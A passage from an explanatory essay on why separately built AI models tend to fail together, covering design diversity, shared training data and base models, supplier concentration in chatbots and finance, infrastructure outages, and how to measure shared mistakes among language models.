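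For a second method to guard against the first one's failures, the two must tend to fail on different inputs, which a difference in design doesn't guarantee. This has to hold for the inputs that arrive, so a pair of methods that fail on different inputs in calm years may fail on the same ones in a crisis. If a tenth of the patients in the shock had a condition that gave both methods a 30% failure rate, those patients alone would raise joint failure to at least 0.9%, even if the methods failed independently within that group.

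Nobody has a reliable way to choose such methods in advance. Littlewood and Strigini (2000), in *A discussion of practices for enhancing diversity in software designs*, reviewed the available practices and concluded that existing knowledge supported no strong general recommendation. The experiments with AI-written code give some guidance. Many of Ron and colleagues' programs failed on exactly the same inputs even when they were written in different programming languages. Nogueira and colleagues found that changing the model helped most, while changing the language helped only a little and changing the prompt made almost no difference. Voting among three programs from one model achieved 27% of the improvement it would bring if failures were independent, compared with 44% when the programs came from at least two models.

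### Several versions or one good one

Even if versions fail together too often, voting among them may still be worthwhile. The usual alternative is to spend the whole budget on one program and test it thoroughly. The first three rows below come from the reanalysis by Littlewood and colleagues, and the last comes from Ron and colleagues.

| Experiment | One version fails | A majority of three fails | Improvement |
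|---|---|---|---|
| Students, 1986 | 0.070% | 0.0037% | 19 times |
| NASA, mildest condition | 0.0038% | 0.0018% | 2 times |
| NASA, harshest condition | 2.9% | 0.24% | 12 times |
| Coding agents, 2026 | 0.039% | 0.013% | 3 times |

These gains are real but far smaller than they would be if the programs failed independently. In that case, the individual failure rates of the 1986 programs imply an improvement of about 600 times. The figures are also averages over every possible trio, and some trios in 1986 were less reliable than some single programs. In the 2026 experiment, one bad program caused more than half of the failures, so much of the improvement came from outvoting it.

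Hatton (1997), in *N-version design versus one good version*, concluded that several versions are more reliable than one good one, and cheaper in the long run, especially where failure is expensive. Hatton also expected the advantage to grow as the versions improved. Littlewood and colleagues tested this by removing the worst of the 1986 programs one at a time. The improvement from voting fell from a factor of 19 to 7, then rose unevenly to 92, which broadly supports Hatton. In the NASA data, however, the improvement was smallest where the versions were most reliable. Littlewood and colleagues concluded that the dependence between versions can rise or fall as quality improves, and that nobody can predict which.

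*N-Version Programming... For the nth Time* (2009) reports that the software engineer Lui Sha, disagreeing with Hatton, found in 2001 that on a fixed budget a single reliable version almost always beats three that vote. Aircraft makers have also disagreed about this choice. Airbus used separately written software on the A320, A330 and A340. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) reports that Boeing decided against it for the 777 because keeping teams apart would have restricted the conversations between software and system engineers that catch errors in the requirements.

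Language models weaken Sha's argument, since extra versions now take little effort to produce. But in the tests by Nogueira and colleagues, no combination beat the best single model, which solved 98% of problems alone, while the strongest pairing solved 97%. A buyer who can identify the best model in advance may therefore gain nothing from a vote. That is hard to do before a shock, because a ranking from calm years may not hold during one.

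### From written programs to trained models

Eckhardt and Lee's result applies to AI models as well as to hand-written programs. For the ten hospital models, a patient's difficulty is the chance that a randomly chosen team's model gets that patient wrong. Littlewood and Miller's condition applies too, so a second model guards against the first one's errors only to the extent that different patients are difficult for each.

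The biggest difference is that an admissions model has no written specification. The dosing protocol fixes the right answer for every patient, so the kidney disease could change only how often each kind of patient arrived. That is pure covariate shift, and a careful tester could have found the hard cases beforehand by working through the protocol. The admissions teams had only old records to learn the task from. In concept shift, the right answer changes, and so does the difficulty. The 45-year-old with a fever and a cough was among the easiest patients in the old records but is among the hardest in the pandemic, and no test on past cases would have revealed this. Concept shift can also raise the difficulty so far above 50% that nearly every model is wrong and a vote gives the wrong answer.

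AI models also take longer to repair. Knight and Leveson found all 45 faults in the students' programs and corrected them line by line. A team whose model underestimates admissions has no faulty line to correct and usually has to wait for enough new cases to retrain the model.

Eckhardt and Lee's assumption that the teams work independently also fits trained models less well than it fits the students' programs. The students shared little beyond a specification, which Knight and Leveson had checked carefully because an error in it could have affected all 27 programs. The hospital teams' models all learned the task from data covering the same years, none of which included a pandemic.

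## How training on normal times gives separate models the same error

Good training makes separate models give similar answers on each familiar kind of case, even if the teams that built them share no code, supplier or staff. If a shock then changes the right answer, all the models are wrong by about the same amount. Their answers can differ more on cases unlike any in their training data.

### Why good models converge

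Many teams train a model by minimising its *squared error*, the square of the gap between prediction and outcome, averaged over past cases. For any given input, the prediction with the lowest squared error is the average outcome. For example, suppose 5% of patients with a fever and a cough needed a bed in past winters. If needing a bed counts as 1 and not needing one counts as 0, a forecast of 5% has an average squared error of 0.0475, while forecasts of 0% and 10% both have 0.05.

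A team that trains its model well therefore ends up near 5%, whatever software it uses. With 1,000 such patients in its records, a hospital's estimate would typically be off by 0.7 percentage points, and with 10,000 by 0.2. More data brings the ten models closer to the truth about normal times, and so closer to each other. (Some real differences between hospitals would remain, for instance if one admits patients more readily.)

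Models can converge even when none of them predicts well, as Eaton, Goel and colleagues (2026) proved in *Model Agreement via Anchoring*. They considered two models trained on separate samples from the same population, and defined the disagreement D as the average squared difference between the two predictions. They then imagined a third model that always predicts the midpoint of the two. With each error measured as a squared error,

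D = 2 × (error of model 1 + error of model 2 − 2 × error of the midpoint)

Suppose two bed forecasts each have a squared error of 100, so that each is typically off by ten beds, and their midpoint has a squared error of 99. Then D is 4, and the two forecasts typically differ by only two beds.

If two models disagreed a lot, their midpoint would be much more accurate than either. A neural network of twice the size can compute the midpoint of two networks, so if doubling the size would barely improve accuracy, two well-trained networks cannot disagree much. In the bed example, if the best network of twice the size has a squared error of 99, D can be at most 4. Eaton and colleagues proved similar results for other common methods, including gradient boosting, which builds a model from many small corrections.

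Developers usually enlarge a model until further growth adds little accuracy, so making models more accurate also makes them agree more. This fits the trend in language models, where *Language Models Agree With Each Other, Not With Readers* (2026) reports excess agreement of 0.056 between two models from 2024 and 0.178 between two from 2026. The proof assumes nearly optimal training, which real networks may not reach, and it covers only the kinds of input found in the training data.

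### The shared error after a shift

Suppose the outcome y is twice the input x in normal times and equal to x in a crisis. Ten teams each train a model on data from normal times. Their data are imperfect, so each prediction is typically off by 1, independently of the others. At x = 10, the models predict 20, give or take 1. In a crisis, the right answer is 10.

Averaging the ten predictions shrinks the scatter from 1 to about 0.3. The average is still about 20, so it is still 10 too high:

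| Squared error at x = 10 | Normal times | Crisis |
|---|---|---|
| One model | 1 | 101 |
| Average of ten models | 0.1 | 100.1 |

Averaging removes 90% of the squared error in normal times but less than 1% of it in the crisis. Better training has the same limit. If each team cut its scatter from 1 to 0.1, its squared error would fall by a factor of a hundred in normal times but only from 101 to 100.01 in the crisis. The models would also be more alike.

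The disagreement D depends only on inputs and predictions, so a shock that changes outcomes but not inputs leaves D unchanged. A health ministry that compared the ten forecasts on the first day of the crisis would find that they agree as closely as on any other day.

Separate teams seeking accuracy can also end up relying on the same fragile clue. *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) shows this in a small simulation where a model sorts cases into two classes by shape and colour. The colour matched the right class in 98% of the training cases but only 2% of the later ones. A model with ordinary training scored nearly 99% at first and about 14% after the reversal, while a model that used only shape scored about 85% both times. Any team that compared the two on the training data would have picked the first. Few real clues reverse so completely, but a weaker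 change would still skew every model that relied on the colour in the same direction.

Li, Sarna and Lin (2025), in *Quantifying Correlations of Machine Learning Models*, measured how strongly the errors of different types of model correlate on ordinary data. They trained linear regression, tree-based models and neural networks on the same Californian house prices. Every pair had positively correlated errors, and similar types had the strongest correlations. Some of this correlation would occur even among perfect models, because a district where homes cost far more than its records suggest makes every model's prediction too low. Errors of that kind tend to cancel out over many cases, but the error from a concept shift doesn't, because it has the same sign in case after case.

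### Where normal times give no answer

For inputs that never occurred in the old records, there is no past average for the models to approach. Suppose the ten teams saw only inputs between 0 and 20, and the crisis produces an input of 40. A straight-line model predicts 80. A decision tree, which sorts past cases into groups and predicts the average of the nearest group, predicts a little under 40. If the right answer is 60, the straight-line models are 20 too high and the trees about 20 too low. Ten teams that all chose straight lines would also share an error, but it would come from their choice of method, since both methods fit the old data equally well.

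Models of the same type can also give very different answers. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020), D'Amour, Heller and colleagues call a training process *underspecified* if it can produce many models that do equally well on ordinary tests but may behave differently elsewhere. One of their examples is a standard epidemic model with two unknowns, the rate at which infected people infect others and how long they stay infectious. Early case counts show only how fast the outbreak is growing, and many pairs of values give the same growth.

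For instance, people might stay infectious for 2 days and infect 0.6 others a day, or for 20 days and infect 0.15 others a day. Either way, infections at first grow by about 10% a day. But the outbreak peaks with 1.5% of the population infected at once in the first case and 30% in the second. Two teams with the same early data and the same equations could therefore give a health ministry forecasts of the peak that differ by a factor of twenty.

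Independent errors are less dangerous to a group than a common error of the same size. If a forecast fails when it is off by more than 5, all ten forecasts in the y = 2x example fail in the crisis, and so does their average. If the forecasts were instead right on average, with independent errors that had a standard deviation of 10, each would be about as inaccurate as before and would fail 62% of the time. But all ten would fail together less than 1% of the time, and their average would fail only 11% of the time.

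Real shifts often produce both shared errors and differences between models. D'Amour and colleagues trained fifty copies of an image classifier, ResNet-50, on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The copies differed only in the random numbers used in training. On ordinary test images they scored 75.9% on average, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the images, the standard deviation was 2.4 points, and ordinary testing could not have shown which copies would do best. Yet the average score on the pixelated images was only 20%, so even a copy two standard deviations above it would have been wrong about three times out of four.

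A second test used ObjectNet, a set of photographs that show everyday objects in varied settings and positions. Two copies gave different answers on 51% of these images, compared with 25% on ordinary photographs of the same kinds of object. Although the copies disagreed more on ObjectNet, they also shared many errors. They averaged 26% accuracy, so two copies could both be right on at most about 26% of the images. Since they gave the same answer on 49%, they gave the same wrong answer on at least about 23%. With more than a hundred possible answers, that much agreement on wrong answers is very unlikely to be chance.

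The closest case to the ten hospitals is a model that predicts sudden kidney injury in hospital patients. D'Amour and colleagues trained fifteen versions of it on the records of about 700,000 patients, and all fifteen did almost equally well on ordinary tests. When they changed the recorded time of day and removed blood tests that have no direct bearing on the diagnosis, performance fell and varied more between versions. Two versions that differed only in their random numbers mostly changed their decisions at different moments in patients' stays. A pandemic that disrupted the usual timing of tests could have a similar effect, and one version might then catch cases that another misses.

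Later work on language models supports the idea of underspecification. *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?* (2025) tested models on several shifted sets of questions and controlled for ordinary accuracy. Good results on one shifted set sometimes went with good results on another and sometimes with bad ones, so a model that passes one stress test may fail another.

### Agreement between image classifiers

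Researchers have studied image classifiers most closely, because they can collect new pictures and run hundreds of models on them. Mania and Sra (2020), in *Why do classifier accuracies show linear trends under distribution shift?*, began with the finding that two ImageNet classifiers are right together or wrong together about 25 percentage points more often than independence predicts. If each is right on 75% of images, both are wrong on about 19%, three times the 6% expected. The paper also compared 66 classifiers in pairs. In every pair, the less accurate model was right and the more accurate one wrong on fewer than 9% of images, so a weaker backup would have corrected few of a stronger model's mistakes, even on ordinary pictures.

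Accuracy on shifted images often rises in a straight line with accuracy on ordinary ones. In *Agreement-on-the-Line*, Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022) tested hundreds of neural networks on more than twenty benchmarks and found that where accuracy followed a line, agreement between pairs of networks followed almost the same line. On satellite images, for example, the slopes were 0.952 for accuracy and 0.954 for agreement. On these shifts, networks that became less accurate also agreed less with each other, which is evidence that their errors differed. The result also suggested using falling agreement as a simple warning of falling accuracy, since anyone can measure agreement without knowing the right answers.

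From the start, the pattern failed on images of cancer tissue and pictures from wildlife cameras, and the slopes matched only for neural networks. *Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* (2024) found another exception that matters more for organisations that adapt the same large model. When the researchers lightly adapted copies of one base model, the copies tended to keep agreeing as their accuracy fell. Starting each copy's final layer from different random values prevented this, but giving each copy a different random sample of the training data did not. If ten hospitals adapted one base model to their own records, their models might therefore vary less than the separate data would suggest.

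*ODP-Bench* (2025) partly confirms the earlier results. It found that agreement still ranks models well by their accuracy on some shifted data, with rank correlations of 0.93 and 0.98 on two image sets, where 1 would be a perfect ranking. But other studies have undermined the idea that a model that does well in normal times will also do relatively well after a shift. Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, found real data on which the models that were more accurate before the shift did worse after it. They argued that earlier studies could miss such cases because of the models they tested. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, showed that noisy data and irrelevant inputs can be enough to reverse the relationship.

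Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, showed that most of the leading benchmarks do not change the misleading clues that models might rely on. When a shift does change those clues in a harmful way, the straight-line relationship between models' accuracy on ordinary data and on shifted data disappears. Salaudeen and colleagues suggest natural events such as a pandemic as better tests.

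Averages can hide the failure too. *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) identifies groups of shifted images, sometimes more than half of a benchmark, on which models that were more accurate before the shift tended to be less accurate after it. MIT EECS's account of that work, *Why it's critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics*, reports that some of the best models for reading chest X-rays at one hospital were the worst on up to 75% of patients at another. These studies compare accuracy, so they don't directly measure how often models fail together. But if ten teams each choose the model that did best on old records, all ten models could do badly after a shift of this kind.

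The agreement alarm also can't detect a pure concept shift, even with a better benchmark, because such a shift leaves agreement unchanged however wrong the models become. Steady agreement during a crisis is therefore weak evidence that the models still work, although a drop in agreement is a good reason to worry.

### What decides between common error and scatter

The type of shift matters most. A pandemic brings in some patients whose records look familiar but whose illness is new, and others whose records are unlike any seen before. Ten models might agree closely about the first group and differ widely about the second. Staff would naturally trust the forecasts for the first group more because they agree, but those forecasts could have the larger error.

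Giving models different inputs can make their errors less correlated, but only if the inputs that differ are important to the predictions. Li and colleagues trained eight models on the house-price data, leaving a different input out of each. The errors of all eight were moderately to strongly correlated, most strongly among the models missing an input with little predictive value. Similarly, a hospital model that leaves out a minor blood test would probably fail along with the rest. One that relies on blood oxygen instead of fever and cough might keep working, if low oxygen still indicates what it did before.

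A different target helps for the same reason. If hospitals fill up and start admitting only the sickest patients, a model that predicts admission will be wrong, but one that predicts who needs oxygen may still be right. A more cautious forecast of the same target helps less. Suppose nine hospitals forecast the average need of 20 beds, and a tenth forecasts 24 to leave a margin. If 40 beds are needed in the crisis, the nine are 20 beds short and the tenth is 16 short.

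Training on a different period helps only if that period included a similar crisis and the model can recognise one. In the earlier example, y = 2x in normal times. If a tenth of one team's data came from an earlier crisis in which y = x, and nothing in the inputs distinguishes crisis from calm, the best single rule is y = 1.9x. In a new crisis, at x = 10, that model predicts 19, while a model trained only on normal times predicts 20 and the right answer is 10. If the inputs include a clear sign of the crisis, such as the share of virus tests that come back positive, the model can learn both rules and predict 10.

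Retraining eventually pulls the models apart, because teams do it at different speeds. Suppose two teams retrain every week, one on the latest 10 weeks of data and the other on the latest 100, and the crisis lasts 10 weeks. At x = 10 their models predict:

| | Right answer | 10-week model | 100-week model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of the crisis | 10 | 20 | 20 |
| After 5 weeks of crisis | 10 | 15 | 19.5 |
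| After 10 weeks of crisis | 10 | 10 | 19 |
| First week after the crisis | 20 | 10 | 19 |

The two models start with the same error, so retraining them at different speeds gives no protection on the first day. By the tenth week only the slower model is wrong, and when normal times return, the faster one has the large error. This assumes that the outcomes are known quickly. A hospital knows within a day or so whether a patient needed a bed, but a lender may wait months to find out whether a borrower will repay, and until then even a team that retrains every week has nothing new to learn from.

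## How much data, technology and infrastructure AI systems share

Ten teams can make the same error even if the only thing they share is the period their records cover, and most teams share much more. An AI product usually combines public data, a standard design, another company's general-purpose model and rented computers, and competing products can share any of these.

In UK financial services, the outside suppliers that AI systems depend on are most concentrated in cloud computing and least concentrated in data. *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), a Bank of England survey run with the Financial Conduct Authority, found that the top three providers made up 33% of all the data providers that firms listed, 44% of the model providers and 73% of the cloud providers.

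### Training data

Much of the text used to train language models comes from Common Crawl, a non-profit that copies billions of web pages and makes them available for free. The Mozilla Foundation found that at least 64% of 47 language models released between 2019 and 2023 had used some version of this data. Developers filter the pages differently and add other text, so two models rarely have identical training data. But filtering can't add information that the pages lack. For example, no filtered version of a crawl from the summer of 2019 contains anything about Covid-19.

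Medical researchers also share a data source, MIMIC-III, a free database of intensive-care records from one Boston hospital. Its records end in 2012, so every model trained only on it lacks data from after that year.

Systems can also share data while in use. Two trading systems may be trained on different historical data but receive prices from the same feed. If the feed reports a false price, both receive it at the same time, and their separate training gives little protection.

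### Designs and base models

Nearly all large language models use the transformer, a design that Google researchers published in 2017, and many teams build with the same free software. A shared design matters most for inputs outside the range of the training data. In the earlier example, every straight-line model's prediction for an input of 40 was 20 too high, whichever team had fitted the model.

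AI systems share even more when firms build them by adapting the same base model. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) describes a supply chain in which a developer trains a general model, one or more companies adapt it for a particular use, and a bank or hospital uses the result. A company that knows about the model's weaknesses often doesn't share that knowledge, sometimes for commercial reasons. A hospital that buys products from two suppliers may therefore not know that both contain the same base model.

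This kind of sharing predates chatbots. Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, noted that developers had downloaded BERT, an early language model from Google, 24 million times in one month. They also noted that 700 companies, including over 30% of the Fortune 100, relied on one hiring vendor, HireVue.

For the *2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report*, Garvey, Zhang and colleagues (2026) surveyed financial firms, their AI suppliers and 130 regulators, in partnership with bodies including the Bank for International Settlements and the International Monetary Fund. Of the financial firms, 63% had built internal workflows on outside foundation models. OpenAI supplied 76% of firms, Google 57%, Anthropic 35% and the Chinese developer DeepSeek 15%. Many firms use several suppliers, and at least 33% must use both OpenAI and Google. Two surveyed firms picked at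 random have a 58% chance of both using OpenAI.

The regulators use the same suppliers as the banks. Among them, 48% used OpenAI's models, while 24% used no foundation models. A supervisor that checks a bank's analysis with the same base model the bank used may repeat the bank's mistake.

### Learning from another model's answers

Two models built on different base models can still be trained on the outputs of the same third model. In *distillation*, a developer trains one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. In January 2025 DeepSeek released six smaller models trained on about 800,000 examples that it had prepared with its R1 model. Some of the six were built on Alibaba's Qwen models and the others on Meta's Llama. A buyer who chose one of each would have models built on two companies' base models, but both would have been trained on the examples prepared with R1.

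A teacher can also carry an old error into a new model. Suppose the pandemic has begun and half of the patients with a fever and a cough now need a bed. Ten hospitals train new models on fresh records, but to save effort each takes 40% of its training examples from an older model that still puts the rate at 5%. Each new model then settles near

0.6 × 50% + 0.4 × 5% = 32%

which is 18 percentage points too low. The hospitals' own records differ, but this error is common to all ten. If the older model supplied only 10% of the examples, the common error would be 4.5 points.

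Some distillation is accidental. People post chatbots' answers on the web, and the next crawl collects them as training text for everyone.

### Measuring concentration

Economists measure market concentration with the *Herfindahl index*, the sum of the squares of the suppliers' market shares. If four suppliers have 25% each, the index is 4 × 0.25², or 0.25. If one has 70% and the other three have 10% each, it is 0.49 + 0.03, or 0.52. The index is also the chance that two customers picked at random from a large market use the same supplier. Dividing 1 by the index gives the number of equal-sized suppliers that would produce the same concentration, which is 4 in the first market and 1.9 in the second.

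Kohli (2026), in *Decorrelating the Advice Layer*, gives a concentration index of 0.66 for consumer chatbots, equivalent to 1.5 suppliers of equal size, and about 0.28 for business use, equivalent to 3.6.

The consumer figure comes from the web analytics company Statcounter. *Chatbots IA, le baromètre de septembre* (Belfiore, 2026) reports Statcounter shares for September 2026 of 80.48% for ChatGPT, 10.91% for Gemini and 0.95% for Claude. ChatGPT's share was almost the same a year earlier. TechRadar's *ChatGPT reigns sovereign in the AI chatbot market share* gives it as 80.92% in Statcounter data to August 2025. In April 2026 it was 76.85%, at the time its lowest on record (Statcounter, 2026).

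Statcounter counts the visits that chatbots send to other websites, so it misses people who chat without clicking a link. It also misses users of xAI's Grok, which doesn't identify itself to the sites it sends people to, according to Sync NI. But counting sessions gives a similar result. The marketing firm Graphite estimated that ChatGPT had over 81% of web and app sessions across six chatbots in September 2026 (EconoTimes, *Graphite Estimates ChatGPT Holds More Than 81% of Sessions*, 2026).

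Other data firms found much less concentration. Fortune (2026) reported figures from Apptopia, which tracks mobile apps, showing that ChatGPT's share fell from 69.1% in January 2025 to 45.3% in early 2026, while Gemini's rose from 14.7% to 25.2% and Grok's from 1.6% to 15.2%. Hale (2026) reported a similar result in June in *ChatGPT market share falls below 50% for first time*. Ubergizmo's *OpenAI’s ChatGPT Loses Majority AI Assistant Market Share* (2026) attributes that result to another data firm, Sensor Tower.

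The investment firm Menlo Ventures estimated that Anthropic received 40% of companies' spending on language models in 2025, OpenAI 27% and Google 21%. Menlo invests in Anthropic, so it has an interest in the result.

| Data from | What it measures | Period | Largest share | Herfindahl index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statcounter | Visits from chatbots to websites | September 2026 | ChatGPT, 80.5% | 0.66 |
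| Graphite | Sessions on six chatbots | September 2026 | ChatGPT, 81% | at least 0.66 |
| Apptopia | Mobile apps | January 2025 | ChatGPT, 69.1% | about 0.5 |
| Apptopia | Mobile apps | Early 2026 | ChatGPT, 45.3% | about 0.3 |
| Menlo Ventures | Business spending on models | 2025 | Anthropic, 40% | 0.28 |

Part of the gap between consumers and businesses is probably real, since many consumers settle on one familiar app, while a company's programmers can send each task to whichever model does it best or most cheaply. But part of the gap comes from how it is measured. By Apptopia's figures, the consumer market in early 2026 was about as diverse as the business market.

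OpenAI leads among the financial firms that Garvey and colleagues surveyed but comes second in Menlo's estimate, because the survey counted firms while Menlo counted money, mostly in other industries. A count of firms is a better guide to how many would notice a supplier's failure, but it doesn't show how much of their work would stop.

The market can also be more concentrated within a country than it is worldwide. When Statcounter launched its chatbot figures, ChatGPT led in every G20 country except China, where DeepSeek had an 89.3% share. A shock confined to China would therefore have affected a market with a concentration index of about 0.8.

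The Herfindahl index treats different suppliers as fully separate, although their models may have learned from the same text. Kohli combines the two kinds of overlap in a formula for the effective number of independent investors among the clients of AI financial advisers. It assumes that 40% of the variation in the advice reflects each client's circumstances, and that 48% of the remaining variation is common to all models. The effective number is then

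1 / (0.6 × (0.48 + 0.52 × H))

where H is the Herfindahl index. That gives 2.0 at the consumer concentration of 0.66 and 2.7 at the business concentration of 0.28. Even if every client had a different supplier, so that H was practically zero, the number would be only 3.5. The two percentages are uncertain, but as long as models have a substantial part in common, breaking up the market can't make their advice independent. (How far that matters for market crashes is a separate question, on which Kohli's simulations give a surprising answer.)

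### What financial supervisors know

Banks and insurers have to answer their supervisors' questions, so finance has better records of shared suppliers than most industries. In the Bank of England's survey, outside companies supplied a third of all AI uses, up from 17% in 2022. The top three cloud providers made up 73% of all the providers that firms named, but that figure doesn't measure how many firms would stop working if one of the three went down.

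Garvey and colleagues come closer to that number. The three largest cloud providers served more than 80% of the financial firms surveyed, and Amazon Web Services alone served 46%. Amazon also served 55% of the AI suppliers, so a bank that avoids Amazon's cloud may still depend on it through a product it buys. Concentration worried 43% of the regulators but only 28% of the firms, understandably, since regulators have to deal with outages at many firms at once rather than just one.

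The European Central Bank (ECB) returned to the subject in November 2026, when its vice-president, Boris Vujčić, warned of "heavy reliance on a small cluster of third-party providers" in the foreword to its *Financial Stability Review* (2026). In the same issue, *Financial stability implications of AI adoption in the financial industry* (Weistroffer, 2026) draws on recent surveys and on evidence from banks and investment funds. It found that institutions could face shared risks even when they use AI for different tasks, such as credit scoring at one bank and fraud detection at another, according to EconoTimes' *ECB finds shared AI providers pose risks to financial stability* (2026). They could also be exposed indirectly, through other companies whose businesses AI is changing.

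*The rise of artificial intelligence*, an earlier ECB article by Leitner, Singh and colleagues (2024), warned that concentrated suppliers could increase operational risk and that widespread use of AI could make firms behave more alike. The 2026 paper called for better data on AI use and stronger oversight of critical providers. Anand, Seers and Wilkes (2026) report in *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* that three US regulators were questioning banks about their use of advanced models, including whether any came from China, while European supervisors were pressing banks to improve their recovery plans.

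### Do shared parts cause shared failures?

Concentration figures measure how many systems share a part, but not whether that part makes them fail on the same cases. Bommasani and colleagues ran the first direct test of this. They counted a *systemic failure* whenever every model was wrong about the same person, and divided the rate of these failures by the rate expected if the models failed independently. A score of 1 means no more overlap than chance. If two models each fail on 10% of people and both fail on 3%, the score is 3, because independent models would both fail on 1%. By the same measure, two of the ten hospital models would score 6 over a mixture of calm and crisis days.

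The first experiment varied whether models shared training data. One dataset held 1,000 German credit contracts and another held US census records for 3.6 million people. The researchers used the census records to train three models to predict whether a person had a job, what their income was relative to the poverty line, and whether they had health insurance. In one version all three models learned from the same people, while in the other each learned from a separate sample of the same size.

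Models trained on data about the same people generally scored higher. This held across three datasets and four types of model, with some exceptions. The two versions had almost identical error rates, so a buyer who looked only at accuracy would have seen no difference between them. The versions became more alike as the samples grew, just as the ten hospital models do with more data.

Overlap was also much clearer for individuals than for racial groups, whose scores were close to 1. An auditor who compared only group averages could miss people whom every model gets wrong.

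The second experiment tested shared base models, and its results were less clear-cut. Bommasani and colleagues trained models to detect earrings and necklaces in photographs of celebrities. Some models learned from those photographs alone. Others started from CLIP, a large image model from OpenAI, and the researchers either trained only a new final layer on top of it (*probing*) or adjusted the whole model (*fine-tuning*). They expected failures to be most uniform among the probed models, which had the most in common, and least uniform among the models trained from scratch.

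The models built from scratch had the most uniform failures. Bommasani and colleagues suggest that these models picked up the quirks of the celebrity photographs because they were trained on nothing else, while CLIP's much broader training protected the models built on it. A shared base model can therefore reduce joint failure if developers would otherwise all train on the same narrow data.

Among the models that started from CLIP, the probed ones failed more uniformly than the fine-tuned ones. The same was true of text models built on RoBERTa, a successor to BERT. But a third method left 99.92% of RoBERTa's parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) unchanged, and the resulting models failed about as uniformly as the fully fine-tuned ones. The share of a base model's parameters that adaptation leaves unchanged is therefore a poor measure of how similarly the models built on it will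 fail.

These results all come from ordinary data, and the models in each group did different tasks. Ten models that all forecast admissions would probably overlap more. In 2023 Toups, Bommasani and colleagues examined commercial services that different companies sold for the same tasks in text, image and speech recognition. Every service got some of the same inputs wrong, and improvements to individual services over time rarely reduced the number of such inputs. In the test of AI agents described earlier, replacing the model mattered more than replacing the vendor.

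### Outages, chips and war damage

Shared infrastructure can make AI systems fail together even when their models have no errors in common. On 18 November 2025, a fault at Cloudflare, a company that carries and protects traffic for a large share of the world's websites, made both ChatGPT and Claude unavailable to many users for several hours. According to Cloudflare, a database change doubled the size of a file that its software uses to detect bots, and the software crashed because the file exceeded a limit. Anyone who kept Claude as a backup for ChatGPT could have lost both, even though the two would be separate suppliers in a Herfindahl index of chatbots.

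If two chatbots are each down for 0.5% of the year, and their failures are independent, both will be down at the same time for about 13 minutes a year. If both also depend on a network that is down for 0.05% of the year, that adds more than four hours when neither is available. Adding a third chatbot on the same network would remove nearly all of the 13 minutes, but it wouldn't reduce the downtime caused by the network.

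War can do the same damage physically. According to Amazon, drones hit two of its data centres in the United Arab Emirates on 1 March 2026, the day after the US-Israeli war on Iran began, and a strike near another in Bahrain damaged equipment there. Amazon divides each cloud region into *availability zones*, groups of data centres with separate buildings and power, so that customers can keep a spare copy of a service in a second zone. The strikes badly impaired two of the three zones in the Emirates. As at Fukushima, one event affected most of the backups. AI services with a copy in another part of the world could keep running, while those hosted only in the Emirates depended largely on the remaining zone.

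Chip supply is at least as concentrated as cloud computing. Nvidia designs most of the processors that run AI models. Google and Amazon design their own, but all three companies rely on the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC to make their leading chips. If that supply were interrupted, models already running would keep working, but providers could not add capacity. This could matter a great deal if a pandemic or a market panic sent millions of extra users to the same services.

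### Reasons to expect more diversity

Market shares can exaggerate how much systems have in common. Two-thirds of the AI uses in the Bank of England's survey came from the firms themselves, and only 17% were foundation models. Garvey and colleagues found that 75% of financial firms used classical machine learning, older methods that a bank can train on its own customers' records. Many firms also customised outside models or developed some systems in-house. But banks' own records help against a shared shock only if they cover different conditions, and most banks' recent loans come from the same few years.

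Firms also use the same model for different tasks. Garvey and colleagues found that the most common uses were internal, such as process automation (79% of firms) and software engineering (75%), compared with 54% for modelling credit risk. A base model's mistake about unemployment could distort a lending decision at one bank without affecting a programming tool at another, but an outage of the model would stop both.

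In Kohli's formula, raising the part of the advice that reflects local information about each client's circumstances from 40% to 70% doubles the effective number of investors at today's consumer concentration, from 2.0 to 4.0. Perfect diversity of suppliers would achieve a smaller increase. But local information helps only if clients' circumstances really differ, and in a market panic many clients may ask their advisers the same thing at the same time.

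The evidence on local adaptation is mixed. Fine-tuning left models less alike than probing did, but the lightly adapted copies described earlier tended to keep agreeing after a shift. Using different prompts probably helps least, given how little difference they made in Nogueira and colleagues' programming tests.

Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, add suppliers to the market and remove some shared points of failure. A bank that runs such a model on its own computers can keep using it when the model's provider has an outage. The bank can also decide when to install an update, whereas a provider that hosts a model can change it for all its customers on the same day. If many banks download the same model, however, they all share its flaws, and no single operator can correct every copy once someone finds an error.

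## How often today's language models make the same mistakes

Shared data, designs and suppliers are reasons to expect language models to make the same mistakes. Researchers can test this by giving many models the same questions and comparing their wrong answers. None of the studies so far took place during a shared shock, so they are only indirect evidence of how models would behave in one.

### Measuring shared mistakes

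The simplest measure is how often two models give the same answer, but this rate rises with accuracy. If two models are each right 90% of the time and their errors are independent, both are right on 81% of questions, so they agree at least that often. At 50% accuracy the minimum is 25%, as Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) point out in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*.

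Suppose two models answer ten questions with four options each. Their mistakes are in bold:

| Question | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer | A | C | B | D | A | B | C | D | B | A |
| Model 1 | A | C | B | D | A | B | **A** | **B** | **D** | **C** |
| Model 2 | A | C | B | D | A | **C** | C | **B** | **D** | **B** |

The models agree on seven questions, and both are right on five of those. Both are wrong on questions 8, 9 and 10, and they give the same wrong answer on 8 and 9. *Wrong-answer agreement* is how often two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong. Here it is two out of three, or 67%. If the models picked among the three wrong options at random, it would be 33%.

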